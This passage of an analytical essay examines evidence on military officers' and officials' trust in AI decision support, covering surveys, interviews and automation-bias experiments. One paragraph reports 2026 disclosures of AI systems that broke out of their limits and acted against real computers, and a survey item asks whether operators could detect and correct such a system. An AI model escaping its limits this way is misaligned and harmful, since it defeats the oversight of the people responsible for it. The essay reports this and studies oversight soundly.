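| Pearl Harbor system | Some tasks in 90 minutes, not 15 hours | During tests on live data | Easily during tests | Officers tested it beside headquarters |
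| Pilot's Associate | Demonstrations in a simulator | In combat, within seconds | Often not | Helped to design it |
| Raven Sentry | Warnings that attacks later bore out | Days or weeks later, sometimes never | A false alarm can, a missed attack can't | Analysts checked its warnings |
| Transcom apps | A daily summary in 15 seconds | Hours or days later, if noticed | Usually | Sat beside the developers |
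| Special operations tool | Threat warnings in seconds | At once, or never | Often not | The command's own team built it |

The tools that lasted or spread mostly gave quick, visible results and made mistakes that people could correct. The special operations tool was an exception because its errors could be irreversible, which suggests that commanders will accept that risk when waiting is also dangerous. Users were involved with all seven tools, including the one that failed. Their involvement probably helped developers choose useful problems, but it couldn't make a weak technology work.

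The successful tools also sped up jobs that people already did. Users could immediately compare the new method with the old one, and most could return to the old one if they had to. None of these tools chose a campaign plan, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a commander would let software choose one.

These cases are also a biased sample, because people write up successes more often than failures. Suppose that 80 of 100 projects involve their users closely and that this makes no difference to the outcome. If 20 projects succeed, about 16 will have involved their users closely. Someone who reads only about the successes will find close involvement in four out of five and may conclude that it caused them. To check whether it did, they would need to know how common it was among the 80 failures, which few people describe.

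Organisations have reasons not to document their own programmes fully. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write a history of its Strategic Computing programme, but the official who took over the responsible office wanted to cancel the history. Roland and Shiman (2002) recall in *Strategic Computing* that he feared a favourable account would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use a critical one. DARPA withdrew its funding before they had finished. They found little sign of a cover-up, but they never got full access to the records, and they obtained better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former employees.

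Some of Transcom's wartime prototypes are still in use, which implies that staff have dropped others. It would be useful to know why, but the public account describes the ones that worked.

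## Surveys and interviews with officers and officials

Researchers have asked officers and officials which systems they would trust, though often the systems didn't exist yet. The most detailed survey is Lushenko's. He carried it out at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and published it in January 2026. He received nearly 100 usable responses, according to his earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Each officer rated nine imaginary systems, for a total of more than 800 ratings.

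### Nine features, varied at random

Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" against an enemy of similar strength. A computer randomly set nine features of the technology: where it operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), its purpose, its precision, how much it did without human control, how many civilians died, how many American soldiers it saved, how much it helped the mission, who regulated it and which other country used it. The officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 3 became 0.5.

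Researchers call this design a conjoint experiment. It lets them separate the effect of each feature from the effects of the others. Suppose they showed officers only two systems, a precise one under international regulation and an imprecise one under none. If the officers preferred the first, nobody could tell whether precision or regulation was the reason. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem because a computer picks each feature independently, so a precise system is as likely as an imprecise one to be unregulated, to operate in space or to kill many civilians.

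The ratings fell into three groups of about 270, one for each level of precision, and the other features roughly balanced out between the groups. Average trust was 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision, so the extra precision itself added an estimated 0.11. Some people give everything high marks, so nine ratings from one officer contain less information than nine ratings from nine officers. Lushenko's calculations allow for this. He also showed the officers one scenario twice, before and after the other nine. Their two answers agreed 87% of the time, so a few officers rated an identical system differently within minutes.

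| Feature | Higher trust | Lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Fewest: about 0.78 | Most: 0.47 |
| Precision | Maximum: 0.70 | Moderate: 0.59 |
| Control | Shared between person and machine: 0.68 | Fully autonomous: 0.59 |
| Regulation | International: 0.67 | None: about 0.58 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection: 0.68 | Strikes: about 0.61 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the averages and effects that Lushenko reports.)

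Civilian deaths affected officers' trust nearly three times as much as precision did. Officers also trusted systems used to protect troops (0.66) more than those used for strikes. They preferred shared control to both full autonomy and manual operation, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. Where the system operated and which other country had it made no measurable difference to their trust, even when that country was China or Russia.

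In *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), average trust in AI-enabled machines fell below the midpoint of 0.5 only at the worst level of civilian casualties. Even fully autonomous systems scored slightly above it, at 0.59. The paper's summary, that service members question the merits of working alongside such machines, fits some respondents better than it fits the average. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

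Officers trusted systems under international regulation more than unregulated ones. Systems under US regulation scored 0.66, compared with 0.67 under international regulation, a difference that is not statistically significant. The officers wanted the technology to be regulated, but the averages don't show that they cared much who regulated it.

The effect of regulation on trust is also odd, because Lushenko defines trust as expected performance, and the random design balanced precision and casualties between regulated and unregulated systems. Officers may have assumed that regulated systems were safer in ways the scenario didn't mention. They may also have been thinking about blame. Lushenko suggests that political approval could help shield commanders when something goes wrong. He also found that officers who favoured congressional approval for AI tended to trust it more, though that evidence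 is weaker because he didn't assign those opinions at random. If officers were thinking about blame, the survey's measure of trust in a machine partly reflected their confidence that the institution would support whoever used it.

An average effect can also differ greatly from the effect in a particular type of scenario. Suppose precision raises trust by 0.30 for strikes and has no effect for other purposes, and a quarter of the scenarios involve strikes. The average effect would be only 0.075. Lushenko examined some combinations and found that full autonomy in strikes reduced trust by 0.12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

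### What the officers were judging

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making, meaning advice to leaders who debate whether and how to use force. But the scenario describes something closer to a weapon. It has a platform, may carry out strikes, and comes with a death count. In a Modern War Institute article that draws on the same survey, he describes it as a study of trust in working with machines "on the battlefield".

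Lushenko argues that the attitudes probably carry over, because senior officers have to connect tactics with strategy and may judge AI by similar standards at every level. That is possible, but the survey can't show it. An officer can ask for a drone that identifies tanks correctly 95% of the time, but has no equivalent figure to ask for when software ranks three campaign plans. He invites researchers who disagree to rewrite the scenarios around strategic questions such as deterrence or how to end a war.

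I think a more basic problem is that the officers knew too much.

The survey's scenario told officers how precise the system was and how the operation had turned out. A real commander must decide whether to rely on a system before knowing either, and may have only a few dozen trials to go on. An officer who gives a low rating after reading that many civilians died is judging a known outcome, whereas trust is an expectation about a future one. The survey therefore shows much more about what officers would want from a system than about how they would decide whether a particular system offered it.

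Lushenko surveyed only officers who happened to be at the two colleges and were willing to answer, so his averages are not a reliable estimate of trust across the US officer corps. The officers answered in October 2023, and trust may have risen or fallen among those who have since used the Maven Smart System or had a language model draft their staff papers. Lushenko adds that a questionnaire can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

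### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

In the same month and at the same colleges, Lushenko ran a second experiment that dealt more directly with the question of advice. He varied only the level of the decisions and who oversaw them, which produced four kinds of warfare (Lushenko 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

| | A person oversees | A machine oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Battlefield decisions** | Centaur | Minotaur |
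| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic | Singleton |

Each officer read about one of the four types of warfare, or about a baseline version that specified neither feature, and rated their trust in it and support for it from 1 to 5. "Mosaic" warfare is the closest of the four to AI advising leaders, because algorithms forecast enemy moves and help identify a suitable strategy while people keep control. Trust in it was 10.5% lower than in the baseline. Trust in "singleton" warfare, where the machine has more control over strategy than people do, was 18.8% lower.

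Officers minded AI in strategy much less when a person oversaw it. The comparison doesn't show whether they would trust it less than a human planning staff, because the baseline was also an AI system. Attitudes to battlefield systems also may not carry over to strategic ones, since Lushenko reports that trust varied with the level of decision as well as the type of oversight.

Lushenko found that officers supported "minotaur" warfare, in which machines direct people in combat, more than any of the other three kinds, and that their support for it was significantly higher than their trust in it. He calls this a serious problem because officers may feel obliged to embrace ways of fighting that go against their own judgement. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he says that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities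 they don't trust". He says leaders at the top of the armed forces tell them that AI will change war and that the US must use it to stay ahead.

There are less worrying explanations for this gap. An earlier survey of the American public by Lushenko, Sarah Kreps and others found the same gap, and one of his co-authors told PsyPost that people's reasons included a fear of missing out, a hope that later versions would be more trustworthy and a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks. The last two can be sensible. Suppose a ship's crew can stop 20% of incoming missiles and an automated defence can stop 60%. An officer would be right to want the automated defence installed without trusting it with her life.

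The ratings for support and trust may not be comparable either. An officer could consistently rate her support at 4 because she thinks the Army should develop the technology, and her trust at 3 because she wouldn't yet risk her battalion on it. The gap becomes dangerous when leaders assume that support for a programme means its future users think it works.

Officers also tended to trust AI more if they thought that other countries' adoption of it compelled the US to follow, or if they saw a moral obligation to use it abroad. More educated officers trusted it less. Lushenko didn't assign these characteristics at random, so other factors, such as age or the kind of job an officer has done, may explain the differences in trust.

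### Cadets, air controllers and the public

Trust seems likely to grow as younger people rise through the ranks. In November 2023 Lushenko gave his nine-feature survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the systems more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

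*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. In the podcast, Sparrow points out that growing up with a technology can make people wiser about it, but can also stop them noticing what is wrong with it. The cadets may tolerate error because they understand that no system is perfect, or because they have not yet seen what happens when a strike hits the wrong building.

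Cadets at West Point hold a similar mixture of views, which a single trust score would have hidden. Defense One (2026) reports that nearly 88% of the cadets in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues saw strong beneficial uses for AI, compared with 72.5% of the public, and 79.5% called it exciting, compared with 61.6%. But about twice as many cadets as members of the public worried about its dangerous consequences.

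An older study suggests that the situation matters as much as the person. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed the troops who call in air strikes and coordinate them with ground forces. According to the Modern War Institute article, these troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Schneider and Macdonald called this the "warm fuzzy" problem. Drone operators were among those who disputed the findings. The drones also had human pilots, working remotely, so the reluctance can't have come from a machine making the decisions. Some of what people call distrust of AI may likewise be a wish for the other party to share the danger.

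Two other studies provide little direct evidence of military leaders' trust in AI. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on how the level of autonomy affects support for using force, trust in the system and blame for the drone operator when civilians die. The sample represented the American public, so the results are relevant to the political pressure on leaders, not to leaders' own trust. *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, by Miron and colleagues, covers senior British officers' views on enhancing people's abilities, which are at best indirect evidence of their views on software that recommends a plan. Lushenko nonetheless cites the study as a sign that military attitudes are similar across countries.

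### Trust borrowed from people

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on published research and on interviews with experts and users in defence, universities and industry between September 2021 and February 2022. It builds on earlier work by QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and assumes that armed forces need trust to adopt AI effectively. Its interviews can reveal reasons for trust that a rating scale leaves out, but they don't show how many people trust a system.

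Balis and O'Neill found high confidence in the AI decision support then in use in British defence. They attributed this to the algorithms being fairly simple and predictable, and to the users being a small group who had helped to develop the systems or knew the people who had. These users had extended their trust in the developers to the software.

A retired French colonel, François Villiaumey, described how his army had dealt with a similar problem. When it brought in machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army restored it by making each machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. Because the choice was random, the supervisor couldn't prepare one good parachute for himself, so he had a strong reason to keep the machine in order. Soldiers who couldn't inspect the mechanism could rely on the supervisor's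 wish to stay alive, which they understood.

The same seems hard to do for a campaign plan. A software engineer can't share a general's risk in a comparable way, and nobody can test the plan in a randomly chosen war. Balis and O'Neill also expect borrowed trust to fade as systems spread to people who have never met the developers. They suggest bringing developers closer to users, as French procurement rules allow some units to do, but a company can't send its engineers to every headquarters.

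Balis and O'Neill divide trust in military AI into five parts. A colonel might accept that software should plan fuel convoys (the purpose) but doubt the photographs of the roads (the data). She might not understand how the program weighs the photographs (the process), yet find that its schedules usually work (the output). She also needs a headquarters that can use the schedules and people trained to question them (the organisation). Balis and O'Neill say the five parts multiply, so total trust is zero if any part is zero. If each part were 0.9, the total would be about 0.59.

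Balis and O'Neill don't measure any of the five factors, so multiplying them is only a way of thinking about trust. It is useful for showing that better algorithms won't help a commander who thinks the data is bad. It is less convincing about the process because, as they themselves observe, most people don't know how their phones work but trust them after good experience. They argue that trust in outputs will be easiest to build where staff can check the answer, such as the position of their own forces, and hardest for an enemy's intentions. Some commanders also ask for new intelligence when the first report contradicts what they already believe, so they may trust a machine just because it agrees with them.

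Military users can distrust AI even when they need it urgently and ethical concerns are not the main obstacle. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee says that Ukraine doesn't put ethical questions first and has no rules limiting military AI, because it needs weapons that work. Yet people in every branch the interviewee had spoken to, from tactical units to deep-strike planners, said they did not yet trust the technology. This is one person's summary of private conversations, but Ukraine has about as strong a reason to adopt AI as any country.

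### What American officials said in 2026

The newest survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covers people closer to policy. It questioned 111 American national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries. Slightly under half of those with government experience had served in the Pentagon.

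Asked where AI offered the armed forces the most, 73% of respondents chose cyber defence and 61% chose intelligence analysis, with decision support next. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity. The most common worry, which 62% placed among their top three concerns, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could manage.

In their written answers, respondents were more sceptical about the systems available at the time. They described language models as unreliable and wanted experts to check their output. One thought AI should have no part in national security decisions, while another hoped it would combine sources into a single picture far beyond human ability. Several complained that the government couldn't test systems for itself and had to trust companies' claims. Like Lushenko's officers, these officials wanted the technology but doubted it, though they gave a more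 specific reason for their doubt.

The respondents were most united about what machines should never do.

| Proposed limit | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |

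The order roughly follows how serious a mistake would be, but the table doesn't measure trust in advice, because every line concerns a machine acting by itself. Someone who insists that a president must decide on nuclear war can still want AI to sort the warning data the president sees, and may rely on it heavily. When asked whether operators could detect a system exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 48% of respondents said that it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. These answers are a more direct sign of doubt about human oversight, including the oversight that most respondents wanted.

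The sample probably leans towards people who already worry about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. More than 93% of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. The team sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys.

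Those missing answers could change some results. If only 40% of the people who didn't respond would have backed the limit on lethal autonomy, support among everyone invited would fall to about 45%, no longer a majority. The result on nuclear weapons is much harder to overturn. Even if only 30% of the people who didn't respond agreed that humans must make the decision, a small majority of everyone invited would still agree.

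### Why nobody can plot a trend

Comparing the 2023 and 2026 surveys can't reliably show whether trust has changed, because they used different questions and respondents. None of the surveys described here was repeated with the same respondents and questions, and Lushenko acknowledges that his data comes from a single point in time. Any claim that defence leaders now trust AI more or less than they did therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as what they buy, use and say in public.

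Repeating a survey would help, but average trust could change simply because armies constantly replace their people. If 80 senior officers have an average trust of 0.60 and 20 junior officers average 0.75, the overall average is 0.63. If, ten years later, 40 of the seniors have retired and been replaced by newcomers who average 0.75, the overall average is 0.69, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers would have to question the same individuals again to find out whether experience had changed them. For example, cadets who start out trusting may well grow warier as they see errors.

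A trend in trust would also mean little without a record of how well the systems worked, because only such a record could show whether the trust was calibrated. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop methods for assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and machines interact.

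A survey conducted only once can become outdated within days. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed a security incident during a test of one of its models. It was the first of several disclosures that summer about AI systems that had broken out of their limits and acted against real computers. Asking the officials the same questions again could have shown whether that news changed their minds.

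## Controlled experiments with AI advice

Experimenters can test whether people follow a machine when it is wrong by randomly giving them good or bad advice from it and recording what they do. This is harder than asking people whether they trust the machine. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran such an experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the US, China, Russia and Britain.

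Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. The aircraft differed in wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. Participants first did five practice rounds, with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, the pictures hid part of the aircraft and participants had only 7 or 10 seconds. The last five rounds were harder, and some pictures hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could be sure of the answer by looking.

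After participants answered, they usually received an adviser's opinion and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for this work or still being tested and trained. A computer randomly determined whether the opinion would be right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

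### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then level off as people knew more about it, and the results followed that pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

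If that is right, a one-day introduction to AI could leave officers more gullible than no course. But the experiment can't show that, because it didn't assign knowledge of AI at random, and people who follow AI news may differ from people who don't in many other ways.

The scale also measured exposure more than understanding. Familiarity, such as having heard or read about AI, made up two-fifths of it, and experience, such as programming or using translation apps, made up another two-fifths. Two quiz questions on how AI works made up the remaining fifth, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both correctly. High scorers were therefore mostly people who had encountered AI often, and few of them could answer both questions.

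### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – when the adviser was a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
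| – when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – when told testing was still going on | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Automation bias, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

(The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14% and 23%, but the ratio between the groups is similar.)

Neither the cadets nor the young civilians cared much whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the civilians hardly reacted to that description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

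In this experiment, the advisers described as well-tested were right no more often than the others, so the cadets who gave them more weight were responding to a description. That is sensible when one has never seen an adviser work, but an officer who does the same depends on the honesty of whoever wrote the description. Several of the American officials surveyed in 2026 complained about this dependence.

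The cadets were also less likely to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They did so in 20 of 516 easier rounds, compared with 143 of 1,592 for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% and 18.2% in rounds where the AI was wrong, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. According to the paper, the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals don't fit that description. An AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each would have received AI advice about 1,560 times. The actual total, 1,592, is close to that, which suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI agreed was apparently counted as having rejected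 correct advice.

The AI was right in about half the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds in which it was right. It's hard to believe that participants rejected nine in ten correct recommendations, and many had probably already chosen the right answer. Cadets were better at the task and would have had less reason to switch, so the near-identical rates don't show that the two groups were equally averse to the AI's advice.

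### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military and AI training at West Point, although they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches every cadet the basics of working with AI, and the cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background scale, compared with 0.25 for the public.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets could tell the aircraft apart. Guessing between "friend" and "enemy" is right half the time, and the public managed only 52% in practice, with clear pictures and no time pressure. People who can't do the task lose nothing by adopting the adviser's answer, even if it is wrong. Some of the public's 143 cases of "bias" may just be people exchanging one guess for another.

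Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, and the gap between the groups remained. That is some evidence against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a poor test of skill. If every member of the public had guessed, their practice scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25, so most of the variation was luck, and adjusting for these scores removes little of the effect of real skill.

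The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that lessons about AI made the difference. Once Kahn and colleagues separated the cadets from the public, a person's background in AI didn't predict automation bias. More general military training could still have helped, for example by teaching cadets to stick to a judgement under pressure.

The groups differed in other ways too. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that the average person still knew little about AI, which is plausible but untested. The public came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. The cadets' course director had invited them to take part for a tiny amount of course credit, and they had good reason to take a military task seriously, perhaps more than people filling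 in an online survey did.

A fairer test would give the training to a random half of one class of cadets and examine both halves in the same week. Some training may work quickly, since two minutes of it made NATO officials less overconfident in their estimates about world affairs. But estimating odds is a different skill from resisting confidently worded advice from an AI.

### Advice about whom to kill

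Participants face no consequences for misidentifying a picture of an aircraft. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the decision feel serious by telling participants that they were operating an armed drone and reminding them that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight grey images one after another, for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with the symbol of either an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

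In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample reversed their answers in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online reversed their answers in 67.3% of such cases. The robot's appearance made little difference. A machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box changed people's answers in 65.1% of cases, compared with 67.9% for an animated humanoid that talked and gestured.

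This was not as clearly foolish as the paper's title suggests. Participants could no longer see the images to check their answers, and nobody told them how well they were doing. On average they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. A person who is only half sure, and thinks the adviser is better, should take the advice. Those who changed their answer had been much less confident in it than those who kept theirs. The robot disagreed half the time, which was one clue that it was unreliable. A perfect adviser would have disagreed only about three times in 12 with someone who was right 72% of the time. But over so few rounds, six disagreements could easily be bad luck.

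In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet acted as the gunner of a remote weapon and clicked to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had on-screen labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

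Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference, even though the cadets needed help. In one set of films, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the statistical model has the usual logistic form, its estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when he had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. By these estimates, they usually shot the man with the camera, even when the label was correct.

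The study was small enough to miss a modest effect. For that footage, the margin of error means that correct labels could have made the odds of a right decision anywhere from about a third lower than average to about half higher. Dobos and colleagues had also warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which they think may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. But people followed Holbrook's robot even though it had also said it was fallible.

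The largest experimental study of serving personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which covers two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged proposed strikes using a close copy of a real targeting system. The project's outline, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether participants would defer to the machine or prefer human analysts.

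In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The collateral damage result agrees with Lushenko's survey, in which civilian deaths reduced officers' trust more than any other factor. Shereshevsky's team found no evidence of automation bias.

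*Black Box Warfare* calls the result algorithm aversion. But a preference for human intelligence doesn't show that the machine's advice was any better, and an officer who knows of a system's past errors may have good reason for it. The finding is evidence against the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends, though Shereshevsky himself warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

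### When people can check for themselves

| Experiment | Who took part | Could they check the advice? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | No, the evidence had gone | Gave way most of the time |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | Seldom changed their answer |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian officer cadets | Yes, on the screen | Ignored the labels |
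| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Partly, when given more detail | Preferred human intelligence |

These results may differ because people follow a machine when they are unsure and have no other information, but ignore it when they can check for themselves. Military people may also be harder to sway than civilians. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because the only participants who had no way to check were all civilians.

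Which explanation is right matters for commanders, who can't check a campaign plan by looking at it. If people stay independent because they can check the advice, commanders are in much the same position as Holbrook's volunteers. If grave stakes and military experience make people cautious, commanders will behave more like the Israeli personnel and may reject advice that would have saved lives.

A long run of good advice could also lead people to over-rely on a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. The aircraft and drone experiments couldn't reproduce this, because their advisers were right only about half the time. First impressions also affect reliance. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*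 (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a correct suggestion first later relied on the AI more than people who saw a wrong one first. A tool that performs well in its first week at a headquarters may therefore face less scrutiny for months.

### What explanations do

In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information removed the difference between human and machine advice. The study's abstract, reposted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, says that explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations". A commenter on the post, citing the paper's figures, says that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter also says that people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, a problem that explanations from the machine would not fix.

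An approval rate, like a switch rate, doesn't measure whether decisions improved, because officers who see explanations may be approving more of the right strikes or more of the wrong ones.

Other evidence suggests that explanations work best on people who are already convinced. In the pilot study *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians with no medical training to decide which casualties to treat first. An AI then made its own choice, which either matched theirs or didn't. Some participants saw the AI's reasons automatically, some had to press a button to see them, and some got none.

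Agreement with the AI had the largest effect on trust. When the AI had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Without an explanation the odds were about a third lower, but that difference could well have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Explanations had their largest effect on people who already agreed with the AI, so Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it. A general who already favours an attack in the north might similarly find the AI's reasons for attacking very convincing and pay little attention to its reasons for waiting.

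Making people think before they see an AI's advice may reduce overtrust more than explaining the advice afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues cite research on planning healthy meals, in which steps that forced people to reason for themselves reduced overtrust. Such steps include pausing before the AI's suggestion appears and showing it only if the person asks. A headquarters could easily apply the same idea by having staff write down their preferred plan before they see the AI's suggestion. This would lose some of the speed that made the tool attractive, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for military decisions such as air strikes.

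Some explanations also fail to tell users what they need to know. A machine's confidence score, for example, seldom measures what a commander would mean by confidence. Parakh and Feigh gave half of their participants a score based on how strongly the program favoured its own choice, but a badly trained program can favour a bad choice very strongly.

### Learning from late results

Commanders find out slowly whether advice was good, and usually have several sources of it. Parakh and Feigh built a naval game with both features. A player commanded five aircraft and had 30 seconds each minute to decide how many should defend the fleet and how many should attack the enemy's carrier. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and another recommended a number for attack. Each game lasted up to seven minutes.

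Players reasonably changed their approach more after losing than after winning, but they often changed the wrong thing. They failed to identify which decision had caused the defeat and tended to blame one adviser when the fault lay elsewhere. An officer who does this after a failed operation can end up trusting the wrong part of a system.

The analysis included only 26 people, all of them video-game players. Another weakness is that the players got well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and badly trained ones in the easy games. This made it harder to learn which advisers were good, perhaps harder than it would be in practice. But the players saw the score within minutes and could play again, whereas a general may wait months for the result of a campaign and fight only one.

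### The Air Force's trials with real operators

The US Air Force's DASH trials in 2025 tested AI tools with professional air battle managers. In DASH 2, held that summer, teams had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Six companies and one Air Force team first watched human crews at work and wrote software to help them. Teams without the software then competed against teams that had it.

Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options were unusable. For example, it might choose a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud. The U.S. Department of War said the software was as accurate as people.

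Accounts differ on how many more options AI produced than people did. Ten options against three is a little over three times as many, but Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported 30 times as many. The accounts may describe different tools, since two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

That is roughly 300 solutions for each problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes, three times as long as a human team took to write its own three plans. The time saved therefore depends on how many of the machine's plans an officer has to read, and on whether the software can rank them well enough for the officer to safely ignore most of them.

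In Henley's figures for DASH 3 that September, 97% of the best tool's options were viable, against 48% for typical human teams. Comparing the best tool with typical teams favours the machine. If seven tools each produced viable options 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 options from each, there would be nearly a 30% chance that at least one tool would score 97% or higher by luck. But even 85% would be far better than 48%, so the choice of the best tool can't explain most of the gap. It would help to know how many options the judges scored and whether they knew which came from a machine.

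The trials also made some sceptics more trusting. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, said her trust increased because some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The organisers reported no hallucinations (plausible but false output) during the trial. Her attitude seems well calibrated, because she treats the plan as a draft. But the published results describe the machines' plans without counting how often operators caught a bad one or rejected a good one, so nobody can place the operators in the table of bias and aversion.

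Some operators reject an AI assistant before seeing what it produces. The War Zone reports that in an earlier DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger.

### Values, strategy and language models

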